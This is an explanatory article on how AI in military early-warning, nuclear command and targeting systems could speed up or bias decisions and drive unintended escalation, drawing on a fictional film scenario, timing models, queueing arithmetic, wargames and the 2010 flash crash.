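# Human decision speed and machine bias in AI-driven military escalation

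## What is artificial escalation, and why study people and machines together?

Artificial escalation happens when artificial intelligence (AI) used in military decisions makes a conflict worsen, or worsen faster, without anyone intending it. Two prominent causes are machines that act or advise faster than people can judge, and machine assessments that err consistently in one direction. The name comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 short film *Artificial Escalation*. In the film, the United States and China have both built AI into the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders, hoping to give their commanders better intelligence and more time. When a crisis over Taiwan begins, events move faster than officers on any side can follow, leaving them almost no chance to prevent war.

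A backstory from the Future of Life Institute traces the mechanism minute by minute. At 2:18 on an October morning in 2032, a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwanese commanders shoot it down, choosing from options generated by American software called TLDR. China responds with an experimental AI cyberweapon, which spreads further than its operators expected and enters American nuclear command networks. For the next 24 seconds, software on each side reacts to software on the other. TLDR raises the readiness of missile defences, a step that needs no human approval. Chinese experts had built their own system on the assumption that an American first strike would begin this way, so it orders missile launchers to move. People become involved again minutes later, mostly to approve recommendations. A submarine sinks, cruise missiles are fired, and at 3:51, about an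 hour and a half after the drone strayed, China launches its nuclear missiles.

The story is fiction, and the institute behind it is a non-profit that campaigns on AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI models, and it wants governments to prohibit some uses of AI in nuclear command. Max Tegmark, its co-founder, told TIME that the film was meant to illustrate how AI could fuel escalation faster than people can assess events, signal their intentions and step back. The plot also depends on bad policy: China gives up its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, the United States arms Taiwan with missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and nobody sets up a working hotline. The story is therefore not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it is useful because it lays out a chain of causes specific enough for readers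 to test each link.

In July 2023, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky argued in a companion article, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Artificial Escalation'*, that AI speeds up conflict and so leaves adversaries less time to signal and to understand each other. Two opposing AI systems may push each other to extremes that neither side saw in testing. Because nobody has data from a real nuclear war, developers must train the systems on synthetic data and on guesses about what the adversary can do. Networks spread failures and give hackers a way in, while forged information makes it harder to know what is true. An officer under stress who cannot see how the software reached its advice will then tend to defer to it. People end up willingly ceding control "under the illusion that they still have it", and having a human somewhere in the process does not prevent this.

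These claims vary in strength. The shortage of data is hard to dispute. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports it as a common concern, since there have been only a handful of nuclear crises to learn from. The claim about opposing systems rests largely on an analogy with trading algorithms in the stock-market crash of May 2010. Experiments have tested the claim that people defer to machines.

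Some analysts are sceptical of artificial escalation. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions, and that governments will not give AI the role it has in films. That is a good reply to fears about machines with launch authority, but a weaker one to artificial escalation, where the damage comes from warnings, alert levels and advice that people accept. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies, raises the harder objection that wars have very rarely broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Anyone who thinks artificial escalation is a serious danger has to explain why AI would change that record, or show that AI can worsen crises and wars that leaders have already chosen to enter.

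### Escalation, intended and unintended

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Because the threshold depends on perception, one side can cross it without knowing that it exists.

They separate three mechanisms, and the film's backstory has an example of each. Deliberate escalation is a step that a combatant knows is escalatory, as when the American president approves the sabotage of Chinese missiles. Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that the combatant does not consider escalatory but the enemy does. For example, the Americans raised the readiness of missile defences as a precaution, and the Chinese took it for preparation to attack. Accidental escalation comes from mistakes and malfunctions,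 as when an underwater drone destroys itself to avoid capture and also destroys an American submarine. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The RAND team recommend deterrence against deliberate escalation, clear statements about thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and rules of engagement against accidents.

Real cases will often fit more than one of these categories, as Johnson (2021) points out in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*. For example, a leader who orders a strike because of a false alarm acts deliberately, but on a belief formed by accident. This counts as artificial escalation if a machine's output helped produce the belief. The term excludes cases in which a government uses AI to escalate on purpose and gets the result it wanted. During the Cold War, the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a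 ladder with 44 rungs. Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs and shortcuts, so two states may disagree about which rung they are on.

### Nuclear command, decision support and the loop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes the five functions these serve in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces once a decision is made. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so.

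How much AI these systems contain depends on what one counts. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought it was all but certain to enter neighbouring systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security non-profit, wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration was under way and that the safety frameworks to manage it were missing.

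A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends targets, assessments or courses of action to a human decision-maker. TLDR in the film is one example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), AI can draw huge amounts of data from a network, process them at machine speed and give the operator a simple recommendation. This is attractive because it saves time, but the operator does not see most of what went into the advice.

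With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, the first system waits and the second goes ahead. A faster machine therefore directly weakens human control in the second arrangement, because the chance to interrupt may pass before the supervisor understands what the system is doing. It weakens control in the first only if something pushes the person to approve quickly. Su and colleagues found that governments do not use the terms uniformly, which complicates any rule on human control.

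People who speak of a human in the loop tend to imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks this image is too comforting. Petrov's example proves that a person can stop a false alarm, but it doesn't show how often people will.

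### One warning, from sensor to order

Suppose an early-warning satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that satellites and radars already detect and track possible launches partly automatically, and human operators interpret the results. Militaries can use AI at this first step. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could search sensor readings for the odd patterns that faulty equipment produces. Technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, so AI might well lower the risk at this step.

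The signal then joins others in a fused picture, a single display that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would do this and find connections that analysts miss. Fusion helps people who could not read every data stream in time. It can also hide conflicting readings from two sensors, unless the designers choose to show them.

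The next step is to assess whether this is an attack. Software can compare the heat signature with those of known missiles, which helps establish that something was launched and what it was. Whether the launch is a threat depends on the political and military situation, and Agahi warns that AI systems may lack that context. A person has to make this judgment, considering the situation as well as the data on the screen.

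Staff officers, perhaps with decision-support software, then draw up options. The decision-maker will rarely consider an unlisted option, so whoever or whatever compiles and ranks the list influences the outcome. In the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense, advisers brief the president on the chances of achieving the objectives and on the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications, and the president may also consult allies. Shanahan says the time available ranges from minutes, if the plan is to launch on warning, to days or weeks.

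In the last step, action, orders travel to the forces through a dedicated network for emergency action messages, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2007) list as part of the nuclear command system. AI may have a role here too, in adaptive targeting, which means updating targets and guidance as the situation changes.

People, then, make judgments at the assessment, the options and the decision, each time relying mostly on the results of the previous step. An error near the sensor reaches the president as a sentence in a briefing. Shanahan regards this indirect route as a neglected danger. Leaders may not know that AI in an intelligence or conventional system has shaped their view of events, and in a real crisis there may be no time to ask. The process can also skip steps. When TLDR raises the readiness of missile defences, it goes straight from assessment to action because someone had earlier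 classed an alert level as too minor to need a decision.

### Machine bias and automation bias

Machine bias is systematic error in one direction in a machine's outputs. Software that overrates some threats and underrates as many others makes random errors, so it is inaccurate but not biased. In the film's backstory, TLDR's developers biased it by programming it to over-react in everything short of lethal force, on the theory that the operator could always override it.

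Automation bias is a person's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The bias is in the user, and it can occur even when the machine is unbiased. When TLDR recommends DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of American military readiness, the operator passes it on and his superiors accept it with little resistance, as though it were an order. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right.

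The terms are easy to confuse, and usage varies. The Future of Life Institute's policy recommendations (2023) use "machine bias" where they appear to mean the human habit. The distinction matters because each problem needs its own remedy and because their effects multiply. In an invented example, software misreads 20 of every 100 harmless events as hostile, and the officer who reviews its output accepts 90 percent of those misreadings, so 18 false threats go forward. Software that misreads only 10 events cuts the figure to nine. With the original software, an officer who has enough time to catch half of the errors cuts it to ten. Both changes together bring it down to five. TLDR's developers counted on the officer to cancel out the bias they had built in, which works only if the officer has the time and the inclination to disagree.

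### What "socio-technical" adds

A socio-technical system consists of people, procedures, organisations and machines, considered together because the behaviour of the whole depends on all of them. The whole may fail even if every part is sound, and tests of the separate parts can miss this.

A warning model might raise a false alarm for only one harmless event in a thousand, and a duty officer might be able to catch nearly all of these by calling two radar stations. But the calls take six minutes, and the procedure requires a report within three. Eventually the officer would pass a false alarm up the chain of command unchecked. Separate reviews of the model and the officer would find both performing well, because the fault lies in the three-minute rule, which may have been written years earlier for different equipment. A more accurate model would make the failure rarer but still possible,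 while a longer deadline or a quicker way to reach the radar stations would let the officer complete the check.

People also have weaknesses that machines can amplify. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present AI systems could worsen human blind spots, speed up spirals of escalation and flood decision-makers with information in a crisis. If they are right, a tool that improves every report could still leave a leader with a worse grasp of the situation by delivering too many reports.

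A whole command system is harder to study than its parts. Shanahan says that no current model or simulation can capture the entire American nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller arrangements, such as one person using one piece of software, and should be applied to a national command with some caution.

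Even the effect of speed depends on the organisation using the AI. Su and colleagues note that AI could detect an attack sooner, giving decision-makers more time to respond, which is what the governments in the film wanted. If better software saves four minutes, commanders may use them to check the warning, or their superiors may come to expect an answer four minutes earlier.

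## How does machine speed use up the time for human judgment?

How much a few saved minutes are worth depends on everything else that must happen before the deadline. The arithmetic is a subtraction:

*time to judge = time available − detection − transmission − conferring − execution*

The time available runs from the event until a response would come too late. Some of it is needed to detect the event and make a first assessment, send the news to the people who decide, connect and brief them, and carry out their order. The rest is the time in which somebody can doubt the warning. Faster machines can leave more time for judgment by shortening these steps, but they can also leave less by bringing the deadline forward or giving the same people more decisions to make.

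### The minutes in a nuclear warning

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a minute-by-minute schedule for an American response to incoming Russian missiles. The schedule assumes that the president wants to fire land-based missiles before Russian warheads can destroy them in their silos.

| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the missile's heat and transmits the data at once; warning teams report how confident they are | 0–4 | 4 |
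| Staff notify the president and connect advisers; the head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | 4–10 | 6 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 7 |
| The president gives the order, the Pentagon sends it, and crews authenticate it and prepare to fire | 17–22 | 5 |
| The missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 5 |

The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30. If they arrive at minute 27, subtracting 4, 6 and 10 minutes leaves the president seven minutes.

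American procedure relies on two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In Blair's schedule, the ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. A president who waits until minute 15 for the second sensor has two of the seven minutes left. Blair also notes that some senior advisers fail to join the call in time, in exercises and in real situations, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

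Other estimates vary. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two to three minutes at best. A Nuclear Threat Initiative brief gives at most twelve, and the Congressional Research Service, in a separate paper on the authority to launch, cites analysts who say less than ten. Part of the disagreement is about how long execution takes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative brief allows two minutes for launching land-based missiles, while Blair allows ten from the president's order to the end of the salvo. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published in part, estimated about seven minutes from the decision until the missiles reached high altitude.

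Shorter missile flights can leave no time for human judgment. Missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, or in about ten on an unusually low trajectory, while the fixed steps in Blair's schedule take 20. Between India and Pakistan, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated flight times as short as 300 seconds. Scientific American reported that radar could establish a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave 190 seconds of such a flight for every other step. American scientists once needed eight minutes to determine that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

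The deadline is partly a matter of policy. American bombers can take off early and submarines might survive an attack, so a president could decide to respond later. The Congressional Research Service also reports the view that prompt launch options aren't inherently dangerous, because a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That argument is reasonable when tensions are low and a surprise attack would make little political sense, but it is weaker in a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack and a false warning would seem to confirm their fears.

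This schedule follows from missile flight times and a Cold War policy, not from AI, but AI may still affect the hours beforehand. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and operations. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that such non-nuclear uses may also shorten decision times in a crisis and so make miscalculation more likely. A president could then begin the seven minutes after a day of conventional fighting that moved too fast for anyone to explain properly.

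### More decisions, less time for each

People can run out of time for judgment even when deadlines stay the same, because a machine can give them more decisions to make. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes how militaries create this shortage themselves when they expect staff to keep up with a machine's output. Its example is Israel's use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza, where people still had to approve the targets. Unnamed sources in the Israeli military told the magazines +972 and Local Call that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase if sustained for a year.

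Suppose that software sends a headquarters 1,000 proposals in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and that a proper review takes ten minutes on average. The review time and staffing levels in this example are illustrative. Reviewing every proposal would take 10,000 minutes. A reviewer who never pauses can work 1,440 minutes a day, so the proposals would keep about seven reviewers (6.94) busy around the clock. Six would finish 864 proposals and leave 136 undone every day. Seven could finish 1,008, which looks like enough.

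In practice seven reviewers would fall far behind, because proposals do not arrive at even intervals. The standard queueing model, M/M/c, assumes that proposals arrive independently and at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that a busy reviewer completes an average of μ reviews per hour. The *c* reviewers share a single line, take proposals in order of arrival, and never discard one.

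Here λ is 1,000 ÷ 24, or 41.67, and μ is 6. The workload *a* is λ ÷ μ, or 6.94. The probability *P* that a new proposal finds every reviewer busy is

*P = A ÷ (S + A)*

where *A* = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) ÷ (1 − *a*/*c*), and *S* is the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The mean wait in hours is *P* ÷ (*c*μ − λ), where the divisor is the team's spare capacity.

With seven reviewers, *A* is about 19,470 and *S* about 475, so *P* is 0.976. Spare capacity is 42 − 41.67, or a third of a review per hour. Dividing 0.976 by 0.333 gives a mean wait of 2.93 hours, or 176 minutes, before anyone opens the file. The same steps for larger teams give these results:

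| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Proposals that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | 98% | 176 minutes |
| 8 | 87% | 62% | 5.9 minutes |
| 9 | 77% | 37% | 1.8 minutes |
| 10 | 69% | 21% | 0.7 minutes |

Ten reviewers are idle almost a third of the time, and this slack keeps the line short. An efficiency review based only on average workload might well recommend cutting three of them.

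The 176 minutes are a long-run average, and seven reviewers who started with no backlog would take weeks to approach it. But wartime proposals probably come in bursts, which lengthen a queue further. The model also counts posts rather than people. Filling seven posts in three eight-hour shifts takes at least 21 reviewers, not allowing for breaks.

### How overloaded people cope

Speeding up reviews is easier for the seven reviewers than asking for more staff. If they cut the average review from ten minutes to nine, the mean wait falls from 176 minutes to about eight. Everyone notices the shorter wait immediately, but they may never notice the errors that reviewers would have caught with the extra minute.

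In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect officers in a high-intensity war to find several ways to cope with the pace of machine recommendations. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrapping chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt end up hiding the ones they miss. Officers might bundle many small recommendations into one approval. The headquarters would still report a human in the loop, but the officer would know little about the individual decisions and would in effect only be supervising the system, or "on the loop". Officers might also simply accept what the software recommends, or change its settings without permission so that it marks fewer decisions as urgent, displays less information or handles more cases automatically. The effects of changed settings are particularly hard to contain, because other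 parts of the force rely on the same priorities and timings.

This is a forecast, supported by psychological theory and some testimony from Gaza. The testimony also illustrates another way reviewers cope, which is to check the form of a decision instead of its substance. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a target, just to make sure the target was male. That check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but it cannot establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. According to the same reporting, Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

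The source who spoke of 20 seconds also mentioned dozens of targets a day. Four dozen reviews of ten minutes each would fill an eight-hour shift, so volume alone does not explain the 20 seconds unless other duties took up most of the day. A more likely reason came from another source, who said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues also put much of the blame on pressure and incentives from above. If they are right, slowing the machine or enlarging the team would not restore careful review unless the incentives changed too.

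Software can also limit what the reviewer sees. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes systems that filter out the alternatives and display a single best target. The commander can approve or refuse it but cannot compare it with anything. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, adds that when questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. An extra ten minutes would then achieve little unless the reviewer could use them to recover what the software had left out.

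Hill and Gerras instead conclude from overload that human approval in a fast war will be either a dangerous delay or an illusion, and that militaries will probably end up letting machines make lethal decisions. Their argument is strongest where each decision must be made in seconds, as in missile defence, which Talbert also accepts as an exception. It is weaker for a backlog like the one in the example, which three more reviewers would clear. Adding decision-makers is not always possible, however, because only one person can decide whether the United States uses nuclear weapons.

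### Speed against accuracy

People who have to decide faster tend to make more mistakes, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that each look at the evidence has a 70 percent chance of pointing to the right answer. Someone who looks three times and follows the majority will be right 78 percent of the time. Five looks raise that to 84 percent, and seven to 87 percent. The first few looks matter most: cutting a review from three looks to one lowers accuracy by eight percentage points, compared with about four for cutting it from seven to five.

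These gains depend on the looks being independent. An officer who studies the output of one faulty sensor seven times learns nothing new after the first, so it is worth waiting for a second kind of sensor. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system followed people through a hotel's surveillance cameras. The system missed a man who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, and it gave that camera a low priority. After another sensor suggested that he had left the building, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. Besides time, the analyst needed the second sensor's clue and access to footage that the software had ranked as unimportant.

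Haste also changes how people think. Amoroso and colleagues draw on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's simplified distinction between quick, automatic judgment and slower analysis. Both start together, but the quick answer tends to stand if a deadline arrives before the analysis is finished. Kahneman also found that people neglect missing information and build the best story they can from what is in front of them, which for a hurried officer is whatever the software displays.

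The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that the time pressure of launching under attack could lead a president to ignore a real attack or to answer a false one. Which error becomes more common will depend partly on the rules for warnings that officers cannot resolve in time. Rushed officers will pass on more false alarms if they must report these warnings, and discard more warnings of real attacks if they may drop them. Software can also affect which error is more common. SIPRI notes that opaque recommendations from a decision-support system can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

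Extra time improves a judgment when evidence is still arriving and the situation changes slowly enough for the answer to matter. But a target that waits 176 minutes in a queue may have moved by the time someone reviews it, and a careful review of old information can be worse than a quick review of fresh information.

### Does AI give commanders more time?

Supporters of military AI could still argue that better software would relieve the time pressure. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson wrote that AI might give commanders more time in a crisis, a possibility he thought strategists had overlooked. He nevertheless expected AI-enabled decision support to be destabilising on the whole. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, which gives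 intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders.

Whether they are right depends on three quantities:

*change in time to judge = minutes saved − minutes spent checking the software − minutes by which the answer falls due sooner*

Faster software can save little time once a missile is in flight. In Blair's schedule, the satellite detects the launch at minute 1 and the warning teams report by minute 4. Software that assessed the data instantly would save three minutes, giving the president ten minutes to decide instead of seven. Faster conferencing might save some of the six minutes that follow the report. These gains are large relative to the president's seven minutes, but the missile would still arrive at minute 27.

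Amoroso and colleagues call it an illusion to hope that using machine learning to detect launches will give officers more time to decide. A system with an excellent test record can still be wrong about a particular launch. Machine-learning systems sometimes make errors that no person would make, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. With so much at stake, officers would have to check each alarm, which might take as long as the time saved, or longer.

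That argument rests on reasoning rather than timed trials, and it is probably overstated. Officers already compare satellite data with radar, so some of the checking would happen even without AI. If new software saved three minutes and required two minutes of additional checks, the president would still gain a minute. The argument is strongest where AI replaces an existing check, or where the only way to verify its output is to repeat the whole analysis.

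The argument is much weaker for the kind of warning Correll describes. If software noticed unusual preparations two days before a launch, analysts could spend an hour checking and still have 47 hours left. AI can also save time by removing work. In the queueing example with seven reviewers, a filter that correctly discarded 100 of the 1,000 proposals would cut the mean wait from 176 minutes to about nine. The kind of software Agahi describes, which rules out false missile tracks, could help in this way. But its users would have to accept Talbert's problem, since nobody reviews what a filter has removed.

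The third quantity depends on what commanders want from the software, and many want speed. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports similar hopes for the planned American missile shield, where speed makes sense because an interceptor that launches late is useless. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, goes further and wants command systems that let people exercise authority at machine speed, although she would keep a human in the loop for decisions that risk escalation. Agahi writes that AI significantly reduced targeting time in the 2026 war against Iran. An adversary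 who speeds up in response can also reduce whatever time remains for human judgment.

New weapons have cut warning time before. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) recounts that the United States and Canada finished a line of Arctic radars in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. By that year, the Soviet Union had a missile that those radars could not detect and that could arrive in under 30 minutes. New radars in 1961 and satellites in the 1970s restored some of the lost warning.

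Officers could use the restored warning time to identify false alarms. Military planners also saw a chance to fire before the enemy's missiles landed. A 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military response to submarine attacks on missile silos. The American nuclear war plan later included launch-under-attack options. A critique from the Carter administration, also in the National Security Archive collection, said that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy should not require it.

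## When do two fast-reacting militaries drive each other upward?

The pressure on a commander also depends on the opponent, because each side has to judge the other's latest response. The Forge, an Australian Defence website, gives an example from 10 February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, so Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russia then intervened, and the exchange stopped. Almost every step went further than the last, but people were making the decisions, and Russia had time to step in.

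### A model of the feedback

Suppose one side uses some level of force, the other answers at *r* times that level, and the first answers back at *r* times the new level. Each round trip multiplies the level by *r*², so

*final level = starting level × r^(2n)*

where *n* is the number of round trips before a person intervenes. If each side answers at 1.05 times the other's level, one round trip multiplies the level by 1.1025. Ten-second round trips allow 30 of them in five minutes, which raises the level about 19-fold. If each side answers at 0.95 times the other's level, the same 30 round trips reduce it to about 5 percent of where it started.

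| Length of a round trip | Round trips in five minutes | Final level if *r* = 1.05 | Final level if *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 1.1 times the start | 90% of the start |
| 1 minute | 5 | 1.6 times | 60% |
| 10 seconds | 30 | 19 times | 5% |
| 5 seconds | 60 | 349 times | 0.2% |

The level rises or falls depending on the ratio, and faster systems move it further before anyone steps in. Speed alone therefore does not cause escalation. With a ratio below 1, fast systems would calm an incident sooner than people could.

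A modest machine bias can push the ratio above 1 without anyone choosing to escalate. Suppose both governments want to calm things down, and each orders its forces to answer with 90 percent of whatever they receive. If the software on both sides overrates hostile moves by 15 percent, the real ratio is 0.9 × 1.15, or 1.035. After 30 round trips, or 60 answers, the level has risen almost eightfold, while both governments believe they have been backing down. Random errors do much less harm. If each side meant to answer in kind and its software erred by 5 percent, up or down with equal probability, the level after 60 answers would usually be within a factor of about 1.5 of the start.

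Whether the level rises or falls depends only on the product of the two sides' ratios, which need not be equal. If one side's ratio is 1.05 and the other's is 0.95, the product is 0.9975 and the level slowly falls. One restrained government can therefore prevent a spiral, provided its own software does not cancel out its restraint.

Real conflicts differ from this model in several ways. Armies run out of missiles, which limits growth. Escalation also tends to come in jumps, because a new kind of act, such as killing a crew, often alarms an opponent more than a 5 percent increase in the old kind. Leaders may also raise or lower their ratio as the danger grows.

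Rules on authorisation matter most. Suppose automatic systems may act only up to three times the starting level and need a person's approval beyond that. In the example with ten-second round trips, they reach the limit on the twelfth, within two minutes. The rule stops the growth there, but the person who must then decide faces a crisis three times as intense as it was at the start. If a person must approve every response, the effect depends on how carefully that person reviews it. Two officers who each spend 20 seconds, like the reviewer of Lavender's targets in Gaza, complete a round trip in 40 seconds, so they complete seven in five minutes and the level doubles. If each took ten minutes, they would not complete a single round trip in that time.

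### What speed removes besides time

Governments in a crisis also use the time between moves to communicate. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, a concession President Kennedy would not make in public. The following year, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. If a move and the response to it take ten seconds in total, leaders have no time for a private meeting or a hotline exchange between them.

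Delay also gives leaders time to reconsider. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first frantic days, and officials later dropped them, according to AI Frontiers. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge. The United States turned to cyberattacks instead.

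A move that makes military sense can still send a terrible signal. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), Joshua Keating's article in Vox, reports a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a scholar of nuclear non-proliferation. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. Battle-management software then picks the next best launch platform, a submarine just off the Chinese coast. Chinese officers might have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether they are under nuclear attack.

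Signals of restraint are particularly easy to miss. A pause in firing may be an offer to stop or a sign that the other side is short of ammunition, and telling the two apart takes some understanding of the people involved. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. Software that overlooks every pause would raise the ratio in the model even if it rated every attack accurately.

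Accidents create a similar problem. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that it is hard to show an opponent that software acted by accident. A government has to discover a malfunction before it can explain it, and by then the other side's systems may have responded several times.

An automatic response can also be a signal. Keating retells a thought experiment from a 2019 paper by Horowitz, in which President Kennedy programs his blockade to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to pass. The threat would be more believable because Kennedy could not lose his nerve. But nobody could make an exception for a ship whose captain had misunderstood his orders.

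### The flash crash of May 2010

The best-known case of automated systems driving each other comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost about 9 percent of its value within minutes and recovered most of it in less than an hour. Staff of the two American market regulators published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

According to the extracts in TraderPlanet, the market was already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when a mutual fund group began a sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. An algorithm handled the sale, aiming for 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth among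 themselves. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster, although the apparent demand was largely the same contracts changing hands.

The regulators found that these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but made a net purchase of only about 200. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchange's safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover, although the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The disorder lasted longer in individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 percent away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

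*The Flash Crash*, a study based on audit records of E-Mini trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded much as they had on the previous three days. Writers on military AI sometimes blame the trading programs alone, and *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, calls high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers. The study's finding makes the crash a more worrying military precedent, because a test of any one of these programs on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong. The trouble came from ordinary behaviour combined with one huge automated sale in a nervous market.

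The analogy with war fails in several places. One exchange could halt E-Mini trading for everybody, but no central body can stop the fighting on a battlefield, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes. The exchanges also cancelled the absurd trades afterwards, whereas nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Prices recovered because investors thought the shares were underpriced, and no similar force pulls two armies back to where they started.

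Other differences make a "flash war" less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs need no approval for each order, and orders execute almost instantly, whereas most attacks need somebody's permission and ships take hours to move. One side could plausibly act and the other respond within ten seconds in cyber operations, electronic jamming, air defence and automatic changes of alert level, but not in most other military operations. However, trading firms' programs had interacted every working day before the May 2010 crash, while AI Frontiers expects opposing military systems to interact for the first time in a live confrontation.

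### What people do in wargames

Nobody can observe a war between two AI-equipped great powers, so researchers have people simulate one in wargames. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with the institution that a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

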